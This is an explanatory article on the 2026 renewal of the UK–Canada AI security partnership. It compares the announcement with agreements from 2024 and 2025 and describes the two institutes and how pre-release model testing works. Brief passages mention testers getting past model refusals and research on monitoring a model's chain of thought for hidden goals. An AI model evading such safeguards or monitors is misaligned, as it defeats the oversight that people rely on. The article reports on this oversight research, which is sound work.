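# The renewed UK–Canada partnership on AI security

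## What the two governments announced in October 2026

On 13 October 2026, the British and Canadian governments announced that they were renewing their partnership on AI security, which dates from May 2024. The partnership addresses the risks of the most advanced AI and centres on cooperation between the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, two public bodies that study and test AI models. The governments promised to work together on technical standards, share more information about AI risks and widen the technical contacts between their experts.

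### The announcement

Each government published the announcement on its own website. The British version, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), appeared under the names of the Cabinet Office and Kanishka Narayan, whom the government had introduced in May as its AI Minister. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published the Canadian version, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). It has a London dateline because Evan Solomon, Canada's Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, was visiting the city that day.

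The two versions are nearly the same. Canada labelled its page a "Statement" and opened it with a sentence about Solomon's visit. The rest of the wording matches, so Canada's page also includes the UK's plans for its G20 presidency in 2027. Neither page quotes a minister. Both use "we" when setting out the commitments, and neither government offers its own public a stronger version.

The governments presented the renewal as the next step in a run of recent activity, including diplomacy around the UN General Assembly in September. They also recalled that in June 2026 they had jointly urged organisations, through the Five Eyes, to act on fast-changing cyber risks from AI. The Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

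The two countries were already cooperating on AI. On 12 June, Narayan answered a parliamentary question about progress with Canada on AI, which the website Parallel Parliament republished on its page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He pointed to the collaboration between the two institutes and to joint work on supercomputing, including a December 2025 partnership between the UK's National Supercomputing Centre in Edinburgh and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada. In October the governments used the word "recommits" for the institutes' collaboration but did not mention supercomputing, so the renewal covers only part of what the two countries do together on AI.

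Solomon travelled on to Ireland. His department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, closed the trip with a release from Dublin on 15 October, *Minister Solomon concludes successful visit to the United Kingdom and Ireland* (2026). Its full headline describes the trip as a way "to advance Canada's global AI leadership", and the release opens with AI's effect on how countries innovate and Canada's efforts to strengthen its own capabilities. Chatham House, a London think tank, used similar terms that month to advertise an event with Solomon, *Sovereignty is not solitude* (2026), on trust, opportunity and "sovereign control" in Canada's approach to AI. For the Canadian side, then, the security partnership was one part of a trip that was also about industry and national standing.

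### Frontier AI, AI security and evaluation

The governments did not define the main terms in their announcement, and a newcomer needs three of them to follow it.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, from writing to programming, unlike a system that only reads X-rays or only recommends films. Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, was a frontier model in the spring of 2026. A model can stop being a frontier model when a developer builds a better one, which is one reason governments want regular contact on the subject rather than a single exchange of findings.

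AI security means protection against serious harm from AI, such as cyberattacks, weapons misuse and loss of human control over AI systems. It also includes protecting AI systems themselves, for instance from thieves who try to copy a model from its developer's computers. The term overlaps heavily with the older term "AI safety", and the October announcement uses both. The 2024 partnership and the Canadian institute have "Safety" in their names, and the UK institute and the renewed partnership have "Security".

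An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Testers choose an ability that worries them, write tasks with outcomes they can check, let the model attempt them and record how often it succeeds. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall told journalists that the UK institute evaluated Claude Mythos in April 2026 and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). She said that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, and she named Canada among the partners.

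The result of an evaluation depends a good deal on how the testers set it up. A model may succeed at a task it previously failed if testers give it more time or better tools, or switch off its safety filters. Two institutes can therefore test the same model honestly and get different results. This is why the governments listed evaluation methods as well as results among the topics they plan to discuss.

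### Three areas of work

The governments grouped their plans under three priorities: standards, information-sharing and technical cooperation. Each opens with "we will", but the verbs that follow vary, and how much each government has promised depends on those verbs.

The two governments will collaborate on developing interoperable technical standards, which are similar enough that meeting one country's counts, wholly or partly, as meeting the other's. A company that had shown British assessors how it guards its model against theft would then have less to prove in Canada. The governments' stated aim is "recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices", but they did not specify which practices are appropriate or who would recognise them. They will also identify priority areas for later cooperation on common international standards, a modest commitment that a list of topics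 would fulfil.

The two governments will enhance their existing information-sharing arrangements. For sensitive reporting, they intend to use "appropriate Five Eyes channels", which already connect their intelligence services. They will also share much less sensitive lessons on domestic resilience, meaning the ability of a country's economy and society to withstand and recover from harm. The commitment to "enhance" sharing is firm, but the governments attached no measure to it. Nobody outside the two governments knows how much they shared before October, so outsiders can't tell whether they now share more.

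The contrast between firm and tentative commitments is sharpest in technical cooperation. The governments will be "establishing regular exchanges" on frontier AI capabilities, emerging risks, evaluation methods and best practice. They will only be "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, so they could discuss both, decide against them and still keep their word. In a coordinated evaluation, two or more institutes plan the work together so that they can compare or combine their results. The regular exchanges are the easiest promise in the announcement to check, at least for officials who can see the schedule, because they either take place or they do not.

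| Subject | Wording | What would keep the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Interoperable standards | "collaborating on the development of" | Joint drafting work, whether or not a standard results |
| Common international standards | "identifying priority areas" | A list of topics for later cooperation |
| Information on AI security | "enhance" | More or better sharing than before, with no baseline given |
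| Domestic resilience | "share lessons" | Officials exchange experience |
| Capabilities, risks, evaluation methods, best practice | "establishing regular exchanges" | Recurring contact between experts |
| Staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations | "exploring" | Talks, even if nobody moves and no test follows |

Telecompaper's *Canada, UK extend AI security partnership*, a trade-press summary, listed staff exchanges and joint evaluations as parts of the renewed partnership, leaving out the word "exploring". It also changed "coordinated" to "joint", which suggests one team running one test. Coordinated evaluations could instead involve two institutes agreeing on a method, testing separately and comparing results.

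The UK government used similarly cautious wording about staff exchanges when it announced an AI security agreement with Australia in May 2026. *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* said the agreement would "open the door to" exchanges between the two countries' institutes. It made a firmer commitment on research, promising that the two countries would carry out research into emerging risks. The Canadian renewal does not promise joint research as directly, although coordinated evaluations, if they happen, would come close.

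### The form of the commitment

Governments often record such cooperation in a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement on what they intend to do that is normally not legally binding. Solomon had signed one with the UK ten months before the renewal. *Canada & UK sign new MOU on AI, quantum, digital partnerships* (MacAndrew, 2025) reported that he and the British minister Ian Murray signed it in Montréal, and that it set a framework for joint work on digital public services and shared data infrastructure.

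Unlike treaties, such memorandums create political rather than legal commitments in Britain, according to the UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*. Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, takes a similar view in its *Policy on Tabling of Treaties in Parliament*, which states that they "can be considered as creating only moral or political commitments". The British government must normally lay a treaty that needs ratification before both Houses for 21 sitting days, and the Canadian government's policy is to wait at least 21 sitting days after putting a treaty before the House of Commons. Neither waiting period applies to a memorandum, and the British government does not have to tell Parliament that one exists.

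Canada follows the definition in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a written agreement between states is a treaty if international law governs it, "whatever its particular designation". Lawyers therefore look to the drafting for evidence of what the governments intended. Jeremy Hill, a treaty lawyer who advises the Foreign Office, describes British practice in *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions* (2024). In a non-binding text, drafters call the sides "participants" rather than "parties", use "will" rather than "shall", and keep the word "agreement" out of the title. The purposes tend to be broad, and disputes go to consultation rather than to a court or an arbitrator.

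By these tests the October announcement reads as a political commitment. The governments wrote "will" throughout, framed their aims broadly and mentioned neither ratification nor either parliament. The verb is weak evidence, because any press release would use "will". The governments were also not choosing their words with legal care, since they called the 2024 arrangement a "partnership agreement", using a noun that Hill advises against. The lack of anything a court or an auditor could measure is better evidence. The announcement contains no budget, deadline, staff numbers or means of enforcement. It also has no end date, review date or procedure for leaving, whereas the sample memorandums in Hill's slides allow a side to withdraw on six months' written notice.

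The partnership's non-binding form does not by itself explain why the two governments attached no sum to it. UK Parliament's guide notes that memorandums can include significant financial commitments, so the governments could have committed money without making a treaty. They may have funded the work through the ordinary budgets of the institutes and departments involved. If so, the partnership will have to compete for funding each year with those bodies' other work.

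It is unclear whether anyone signed anything in London. Neither version of the announcement links to a signed document, and neither government appears to have published one. The shared text uses the word "signed" three times, referring to the 2024 partnership, the Growth and Innovation partnership that the two countries concluded in 2025, and a September appeal on frontier AI that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, joined. For the renewal itself, the governments used "announce" and "are renewing".

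Other British announcements of the same year were more explicit about their form. The announcement with Australia presented a memorandum of understanding and named the two ministers who would sign it in Canberra later that day. In August, the UK and Ukraine published the text of an AI declaration, the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026), whose closing sentence rules out legally binding obligations. The October announcement has no such sentence, but that does not make it binding. More likely, either the governments published a news item about their arrangement and not the arrangement itself, or the news item is all there is.

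The two governments may have signed a memorandum without publishing it, and it would be hard to trace on the British side. In May 2026 the Foreign Office was asked in Parliament for a list of the non-binding agreements that the government had made since July 2024. The minister Seema Malhotra replied that any department can negotiate one and that the Foreign Office keeps no central list (Parallel Parliament, *Treaties*, 2026). She added that a department may need to draw an agreement of public importance to Parliament's attention, for example through a written statement. In Canada, by contrast, the government's treaty lawyers keep a registry of the memorandums that the federal government and its departments and agencies sign (Global Affairs Canada, *Welcome to the Treaty Law Division*). If Solomon or a Canadian official signed a memorandum to renew the partnership, it should be in that registry.

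## What the countries had agreed before, and what came of it

The October renewal followed nearly three years of agreements on AI between the two governments. The earliest, in January 2024, was about computing power, which both governments wanted more of for their researchers. Canada did not yet have an institute that could test models.

### The January 2024 memorandum on computing power

On 30 January 2024 Michelle Donelan, then the UK's Technology Secretary, and François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, signed two agreements in Ottawa. One updated a general 2017 partnership on science and innovation and named AI among its key technologies, according to the UK government's *Dual agreements cement UK-Canada science and innovation ties*. The other was a memorandum of understanding on "compute", the processing power, memory, data storage and networking that developers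 need to train and run AI models.

*UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024) is a short memorandum covering four subjects: access to computing capacity, the environmental impact of computing, joint research in fields such as climate and biomedicine, and the training of AI workers. The two countries mostly promised to explore these subjects and left resources and timing to later talks. They also wrote that the memorandum "holds no financial obligations and is not of a legally binding nature".

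Hemmadi (2024) interviewed both ministers that evening for *Canada and U.K. are allies, not rivals, on AI*, an article on the Canadian news site The Logic. Donelan argued that governments should share computing resources because none could match the spending of companies such as Meta. The British government had promised £1.7 billion for new supercomputers, while Canada's AI strategy included C$40 million for research computing. The two sums may not cover the same things, but the gap suggests that Canada had more to gain from sharing. The governments had not yet worked out how to share computing resources.

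Donelan also promised in that interview that the UK would share information with Canada about its institute's tests of AI models and their results, noting that both countries belong to the Five Eyes. The compute memorandum contains no such commitment.

The known result of the memorandum is a supercomputing partnership between Edinburgh and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which came almost two years later, in December 2025. Narayan told Parliament in June 2026, in an answer republished by Parallel Parliament, that the partnership built on the memorandum. Solomon said that the partnership "unlocks world-class computing power". The UK government's *Stronger tech ties and international agreements on AI to modernise public services* describes a more modest arrangement, in which experts from both countries share ideas on how to build and run powerful computers. That is useful to people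 who operate supercomputers, but it does not by itself give Canadian researchers time on Edinburgh's machines.

### The May 2024 partnership

Donelan and Champagne announced the Science of AI Safety Partnership on 20 May 2024. It linked the UK's institute, which was already testing models, with one that Canada was still planning and did not establish until November. The ministers therefore left much of the detail for later. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence*, they said they would settle more of it as Canada announced its plans, including by "working toward a Memorandum of Understanding on AI safety collaboration".

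The statement does contain some specific promises. The two countries would share computing resources, create ways to share expertise on testing, and make arrangements for professional exchanges and secondments, which are temporary postings to another organisation. The UK institute would also let the Canadian institute use part of its priority access to the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded British supercomputers, for their joint research.

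Both institutes intended to work with the US AI Safety Institute on a research programme in "systemic AI safety". The governments planned to regularly exchange information about their work on safety standards. They also expected their institutes to help produce future international reports on AI risk.

The UK government's summary, *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), went further than the ministers' statement. It listed "a new secondments initiative" and a joint research programme, while the ministers had promised only measures to make secondments easier and had expressed an intention to collaborate on research.

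### What became of the 2024 promises

There is little public information about secondments between the institutes. The two governments' main announcements about their cooperation, in June 2025, December 2025 and October 2026, do not mention anyone moving from one to the other. The British press release of December 2025 promises secondments, but for a semiconductor research network with £1.16 million of British funding. One or two officials could have moved without a press release, so the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that nobody did. The October 2026 announcement is better evidence that there was no formal scheme, because governments that already ran one would have little reason to be "exploring staff exchanges".

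The same announcements mention no joint project that used the UK institute's priority access to supercomputers. The December 2025 supercomputing partnership is not such a project, because it connects two research-computing organisations rather than the two AI institutes. The institutes may have shared supercomputer time without announcing it.

More is on record about the work on systemic AI safety. Most safety tests examine a model, for example to see whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack, while systemic safety research examines whatever the attack would hit. The AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* describes the work as assessing how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to such attacks and finding ways to make it less vulnerable, including by using frontier AI for defence. An electricity company that can quickly isolate a hacked control system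 has some protection whichever model the attacker uses, even one that no institute has tested.

The UK launched its own grants for this research in May 2024, and the government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* quoted Champagne in support. The AI Safety Institute planned to award around 20 exploratory grants (*Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*). *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reported that the institute had awarded 20, worth up to £200,000 each.

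This was a British programme that Canadians could join, rather than one that three institutes ran together. Lead applicants had to be based in the UK, although the programme encouraged foreign collaborators, according to the business website TechRound. In *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research*, the AI auditing company BABL AI wrote that American and Canadian researchers were co-leading some of the projects by spring 2025. It cited no source, and the claim fits the eligibility rule only if "co-led" is used loosely. The two governments' later announcements do not mention a programme planned jointly with the US institute.

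Any exchange of information on standards would take place in meetings and emails, so outsiders can't tell how regular it was. International reports on AI risk are easier to find, but the partnership did not start that work. The UK had commissioned a report from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, before the partnership began, and an International AI Safety Report followed in 2025. Cooperation between the two countries may have helped.

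### The 2025 Growth and Innovation partnership

Keir Starmer and Mark Carney, then the two countries' prime ministers, agreed the Growth and Innovation Partnership in Ottawa on 15 June 2025. The UK government's *Joint statement between the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom* (2025) covers subjects from trade to fusion energy and has one paragraph on AI. In it, the leaders said they would work together more closely on frontier AI "to support our national security". The ministers had not mentioned national security in May 2024, when they wrote about safe and responsible adoption.

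The paragraph contains two concrete plans. The first was a "partnership agreement" to strengthen the two institutes' existing collaboration on AI safety and security. The second was a memorandum between each government and Cohere, a Toronto company that develops AI models. Cohere would work with the Canadian institute and develop its plans for data centres in Canada under the Canadian memorandum, and expand in the UK under the British one.

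The statement also said that a new trade working group would explore cooperation on "sovereign artificial intelligence infrastructure", and that the two countries would look for research partnerships to "address gaps in AI security".

Both governments soon had their memorandums with Cohere, as BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* noted that summer. Neither government appears to have published an agreement between the institutes. In December, the Government of Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom strengthen ties on quantum and digital infrastructure* (2025) said the countries would "continue to collaborate on AI safety and security" through their institutes, but did not mention a new agreement.

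The October 2026 renewal may be the agreement the prime ministers had promised sixteen months earlier, though the governments did not present it that way. In the text the Cabinet Office published, they described the renewal as building on the 2025 partnership but deepening "the partnership agreement first signed in 2024".

It is also unclear what happened to the memorandum on AI safety that the ministers had planned in 2024. In July 2026 the website of the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute listed a memorandum with Australia but none with the UK. The list may have been out of date, since it also lacked the memorandum with South Korea's institute, which *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement* (Khan, 2026) reported on 8 July.

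Both countries were able to sign such documents. Canada concluded a memorandum with Australia while Australia was still setting up an institute, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia and Canada agree strengthen cooperation AI safety*, and the UK signed one with Australia in May 2026. British and Canadian officials may have already worked together closely enough that a memorandum between them was not urgent, or they may have signed one and kept it private.

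### Canada's $1 million for the Alignment Project

The clearest known result of the cooperation is a research grant. On 30 July 2025 Solomon announced that the Canadian institute would contribute $1 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK institute leads. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, without harmful side effects. The Government of Canada (2025) said the money would go through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which runs a research programme for the Canadian institute.

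The project started with £15.9 million ($29 million) from governments, companies and philanthropists. Canada's share was worth about £550,000 at that exchange rate, around 3% of the starting total. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* named Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences among the other backers. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, and Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

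The money supports researchers at Canadian universities, although BetaKit's headline, which described it as a pledge to Canada's "UK counterpart", could suggest that it left the country. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) announced four projects in February 2026, two at the University of Toronto and two at the University of Alberta. Each receives $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, along with computing resources and expert support. The first year costs $660,000. A second year for all four would bring the total to $1.32 million, more than Canada pledged, so CIFAR would need extra money or would have to extend only some of the projects.

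In Toronto, Zhijing Jin is using game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to look for guarantees against bad behaviour when several AI agents work together. Yonatan Kahn, also in Toronto, is generating artificial data from high-energy physics. Because researchers know exactly what produced the data, they can check whether a model has learned the underlying structure or only a surface pattern.

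The Alberta projects are closer to the institutes' own testing. Linglong Kong is studying whether corrective training reliably fixes a model that has started to misbehave after release. Bei Jiang is working on failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. If a model fails dangerously once in a million conversations, testers who run 10,000 independent conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. Statisticians in other fields have tools for estimating how often such rare events happen, and Brooks reports that AI evaluators make little use of them. A good method could help both institutes, even if they never test a model together.

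The fund has grown since Canada joined. In February 2026, the UK government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and that the first grants were going to 60 projects in eight countries. Canada's contribution is about 2% of the £27 million. More than 800 applications came from 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 of them.

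One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit Bengio founded, which is developing an AI system meant to have little agency. Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board. Other grants support economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and physicists at Stanford who are trying to make the results of AI training more predictable.

The fund may not continue in this form. In February the British government planned to open a second round in the summer. By August the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* was telling applicants that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

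It is also unclear how much the 2024 partnership influenced Canada's contribution. The Canadian government did not mention the partnership when it announced the money. The partnership may have made Canada's decision easier, but Canada could have contributed without it, as Australia's institute joined the same fund in February 2026, three months before Australia and the UK signed their memorandum on AI security.

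### The 2024 and 2026 texts compared

| Subject | May 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Create ways to share expertise | Regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and methods; "exploring" coordinated evaluations |
| Staff | Put measures in place for exchanges and secondments | "Exploring" staff exchanges |
| Computing power | Share resources, including the UK institute's priority access | Not mentioned |
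| Joint research | Systemic AI safety with the US institute; identify other priorities together | Not mentioned |
| Standards | Regularly exchange information on each country's work | Collaborate on interoperable standards; identify priorities for common international ones |
| International reports on AI risk | Institutes to advance them jointly | Not mentioned |
| Memorandum on AI safety | Work toward one | Not mentioned |
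| Sensitive information | Not mentioned | Share through appropriate Five Eyes channels |
| Resilience | Covered only through systemic safety research | Share lessons on building domestic resilience |

The governments said the 2026 partnership had a "strengthened focus", which fairly describes their plans for standards. In 2024 they promised to tell each other about their separate work, and they now plan to develop standards together. The plans for testing are also more specific. However, the commitment on staff exchanges has weakened from putting measures in place to exploring the idea.

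The missing subjects are harder to interpret. Neither government has said that it cancelled the earlier promises, and a renewal does not have to repeat them all. Officials may have left out computing power because other organisations now handle it under the December 2025 partnership. Some joint research continues through the Alignment Project, which the October text also does not mention. The plan for a memorandum may be missing because the governments see the renewal as replacing it.

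Systemic safety was meant to protect the hospitals, power grids and other systems that society depends on. The resilience work of 2026 may cover much of the same ground under another name, though by a different method. In 2024 the governments planned a research programme with the United States, while in 2026 they promised to share lessons with each other. Sharing lessons is quicker and cheaper than a research programme, but it only works if one of the countries already has lessons to share.

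### From "safety" to "security"

The most visible difference between the two texts is the change from "safety" to "security" in the partnership's name. The UK had renamed its institute in the same way in February 2025.

The new name seems to reflect British usage more than a change of mind in Canada, whose institute kept the word "safety". Canada's 2026 memorandums with Australia and South Korea were about AI safety, while the UK government presented its own agreement with Australia, made within months of Canada's, as one on AI security. Even the October text describes Solomon's September meeting as one to strengthen cooperation on "AI safety".

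The substance also changed somewhat. The prime ministers tied frontier AI to national security in 2025, and the 2026 text adds intelligence channels that the 2024 statement had left out. But Donelan had already mentioned the Five Eyes in January 2024, when she offered Canada the UK institute's test results, so the 2026 text partly put in writing what ministers had said earlier.

The two texts do not show whether the new name means that the governments have dropped concerns such as bias or unfair treatment. The 2024 statement referred to "AI risk" in general and never said which risks the partnership covered. However, five months after its own change of name, the UK institute launched the Alignment Project to fund work on keeping AI systems under human control, which had long been a central concern of AI safety research.

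## The two institutes and their access to AI models

In the text that the Cabinet Office published in October, the two governments described their partnership as combining Canada's strengths in AI research with the UK's expertise in testing. That is roughly right, but the UK institute has much more money than the Canadian one, and several leading developers let it examine models before release. The Canadian institute mainly funds other people's research.

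### The UK institute

Rishi Sunak's government founded the UK institute in 2023 to find out what the most advanced models can do, what harm they could cause and which precautions work. Its staff advise ministers and publish research, but they cannot order a company to change, delay or withdraw a model. In an April 2026 answer on Parallel Parliament, Narayan said the institute's role was to build evidence on AI risks to inform the government's decisions.

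The UK's AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Kyle (2025), then Technology Secretary, wrote to MPs that the new name better reflected its focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, published by the AI Now Institute, an American policy group, was critical. It treated the institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of frontier AI, and warned that these systems have security weaknesses. The UK institute's work since then has been broader than Kyle's list. Its website features a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, and the institute is also studying AI's effects on the economy.

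Its place in government has been unsettled since July 2026. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, merged that department with the business department and returned digital policy to the culture department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the prime minister had scattered responsibility for technology across government. Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that ministers admitted in September that parts of the old department still had no assigned place in government.

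The institute seems to have moved to the Cabinet Office, where Narayan now works. On the afternoon of 13 October, the day of the Canadian announcement, its director, Henry de Zoete, was due before MPs alongside the Cabinet Office's top official. But the witness list for that panel in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) also included a director general from the new business department, and at the end of November the institute's website still named the department that Burnham had abolished. The upheaval may also explain why the MPs had trouble arranging a meeting. In early September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that its July request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

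The institute's funding looks more secure. On 24 October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it an additional £120 million to test new AI systems and develop technical standards. How generous that is depends on the period it covers; over three years, it would come to £40 million a year. The Budget as a whole put £500 million towards frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The institute will receive only part of that.

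It also has to compete for staff with the companies whose models it tests. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which MPs published in November, attributed the institute's success to its access to talent and the voluntary cooperation of companies, neither of which is guaranteed. Geoffrey Irving, previously the institute's chief scientist, was also a witness on 13 October, but as co-founder of a different organisation, Resolution.

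### The Canadian institute

The Canadian government announced its institute in Montréal on 12 November 2024 (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). It started with C$50 million over five years, or about £27 million at the exchange rate implied by the Alignment Project's 2025 figures. The UK institute's latest increase alone is more than four times that amount, though the Canadian government may have added to its institute's funding since.

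The fullest official description of the Canadian institute is in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing that officials wrote to help Solomon answer questions in Parliament. According to the note, the institute's purpose is to advance the science of risks from the most advanced AI systems and provide tools to deal with them. A dedicated office in the innovation department handles policy and foreign partners. Neither the note nor the Treasury's announcement of £120 million for the UK institute gives staff numbers, so these sources can be used to compare the institutes' funding but not their staffing.

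Most of the research happens elsewhere, through two organisations. CIFAR, which manages the Canadian money for the Alignment Project, funds topics that researchers propose. In June 2025 it announced ten "Catalyst" grants for risky but promising ideas, on subjects such as misinformation and models that respect human values. In November it added two larger, longer projects, one on AI-generated material that enters the justice system and the other on AI models that serve people less well because of their dialect. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR's programme awarded C$2.4 million in 2025. That is about a quarter of the institute's average yearly budget.

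The National Research Council, the federal government's research organisation, works on topics the government chooses. It had 13 projects under way by the time of the officials' briefing, including work on deepfake detection, safe robots and the risks of AI agents that act with little supervision. Some develop benchmarks and evaluations for AI models, which makes the council the nearest Canadian equivalent to the UK institute's testing teams.

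Canada renewed its national AI strategy in June 2026, just as the money from the old one ran out. In May, CIFAR had committed the last C$24 million of the C$162.2 million it administered for recruiting and keeping AI researchers. That money funded AI chairs for 42 professors at nine universities, bringing the total number of chairs to 143 (The Logic (2026)). CIFAR's *Statement on Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026) welcomed the new strategy and the government's "continued support". For the researchers on whom the safety institute relies, the main effect of the new strategy seems to have been that federal funding would continue.

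Canada is also funding AI safety work outside the institute. In September Solomon said that Canada was investing C$150 million in Yoshua Bengio's efforts to build a safer AI, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). That is three times the institute's founding budget.

| | UK institute | Canadian institute |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2023 | November 2024 |
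| Place in government | Probably the Cabinet Office since July 2026 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
| Main work | Tests frontier models and studies their risks | Funds and coordinates research; may also test models |
| Official funding | Additional £120 million, announced October 2026 | C$50 million over five years from 2024 |
| Who does the research | Its own scientists and outside grant holders | University researchers through CIFAR, and the National Research Council |
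| Developers publicly linked to its testing or research | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta | Cohere |
| Legal power to demand a model | None | None |

### Does the deal join research to testing?

Canada is strong in AI research. It has three national AI institutes, in Edmonton, Montréal and Toronto, and two of the field's founders, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, built their careers there. The legal scholar Catherine Régis, quoted in infonews.ca's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*, thought Canada could use this strength as soft power while other governments lost interest in safety.

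But Canada's expertise is mostly in its universities. CIFAR committed C$24 million to professors in a single round, ten times what its safety programme awarded in all of 2025. The October announcement promised cooperation between the two safety institutes but did not commit any university or national AI institute to take part. How much Canadian expertise reaches the partnership will depend on how well the Canadian institute, a small office in Ottawa, can interest outside researchers.

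The British half of the claim is stronger. The UK institute has tested frontier models for years and has had access to some before their public release, while no public record shows the Canadian institute doing the same. But the UK also has plenty of research, and its institute publishes in leading journals. It did not need a renewed partnership to reach Canadian scientists, because it already funds LawZero, Bengio's organisation in Montréal, through the Alignment Project.

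Canada can add a second government team with different people and skills. The National Research Council can take on work that no university would choose, and Canadian testers have contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to international evaluations. The UK could fund much of this itself, but it would still lack a second government's independent judgement. Canada could gain more, because the UK institute has information about unreleased models that Canada currently has no obvious way to get.

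### How an institute tests a model before release

Pre-release testing starts with an agreement between the institute and the developer, which usually covers who may use the model, how testers must protect it and what they may publish. The developer must then tell the institute that a new model is coming. Without a legal duty to notify anyone, a company could release a model before the testers knew that it existed. The UK institute's arrangements can go beyond testing. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a research memorandum that provides for shared data and ideas and joint publications. The memorandum followed two years of work together that included model testing.

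The company next decides what kind of access to give. Testers normally send tasks to the model over a remote connection and receive its output, while the model stays on the company's computers. This protects the model from theft, but it also lets the company limit what testers see. Access is more useful if it includes a version without the usual safety filters. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers need to know whether it could have helped, because a criminal may find a way around the refusal. Some tests also require the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering. The UK institute and Google DeepMind are studying how to monitor this reasoning for signs that a model is pursuing something other than what its users want.

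The institute then runs its evaluations, often with a deadline set by the company's release date. If testers get a model two weeks before launch, they can measure how well it performs known tasks, but they may have little time to investigate anything unexpected.

Afterwards the testers report to the company in confidence and brief their own government. The company may strengthen its safeguards, delay the release or go ahead unchanged. Finally, the institute may publish its findings or the company may summarise them in the document that accompanies the model, though they may also go unpublished. Some details have to stay private, since a full account of how testers got past a safeguard would help other people do it. But companies can also withhold evidence for reasons that outsiders cannot check. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee of MPs, told Burnham on 30 November that Anthropic had recently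 redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

Anthropic nevertheless gives the UK institute early access to important models. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have Mythos and Fable, two of the company's most capable models, before release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). OpenAI has provided models early too, starting with o1 in 2024. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all sent representatives to the October hearing, where MPs asked how they work with the institute, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Working with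 these companies does not guarantee that the institute sees every model, or sees it early enough to matter.

When Canada founded its own institute, a senior official told The Logic that the mandate included testing models, but that the government was still working out which risks to check for and whether to seek access before release. The 2025 briefing for Solomon mentioned joint evaluations with other institutes and a memorandum with Cohere, the only developer it named, but it did not mention pre-release access. Canada may have arrangements that it has not announced.

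Neither institute needs permission to test an open-weight model, because its developer lets anyone download it and run it on their own machines. The UK institute found that recent Chinese open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A small institute can therefore study abilities close to the frontier without an agreement with the developer, but only after release, when nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

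### What British and Canadian law requires

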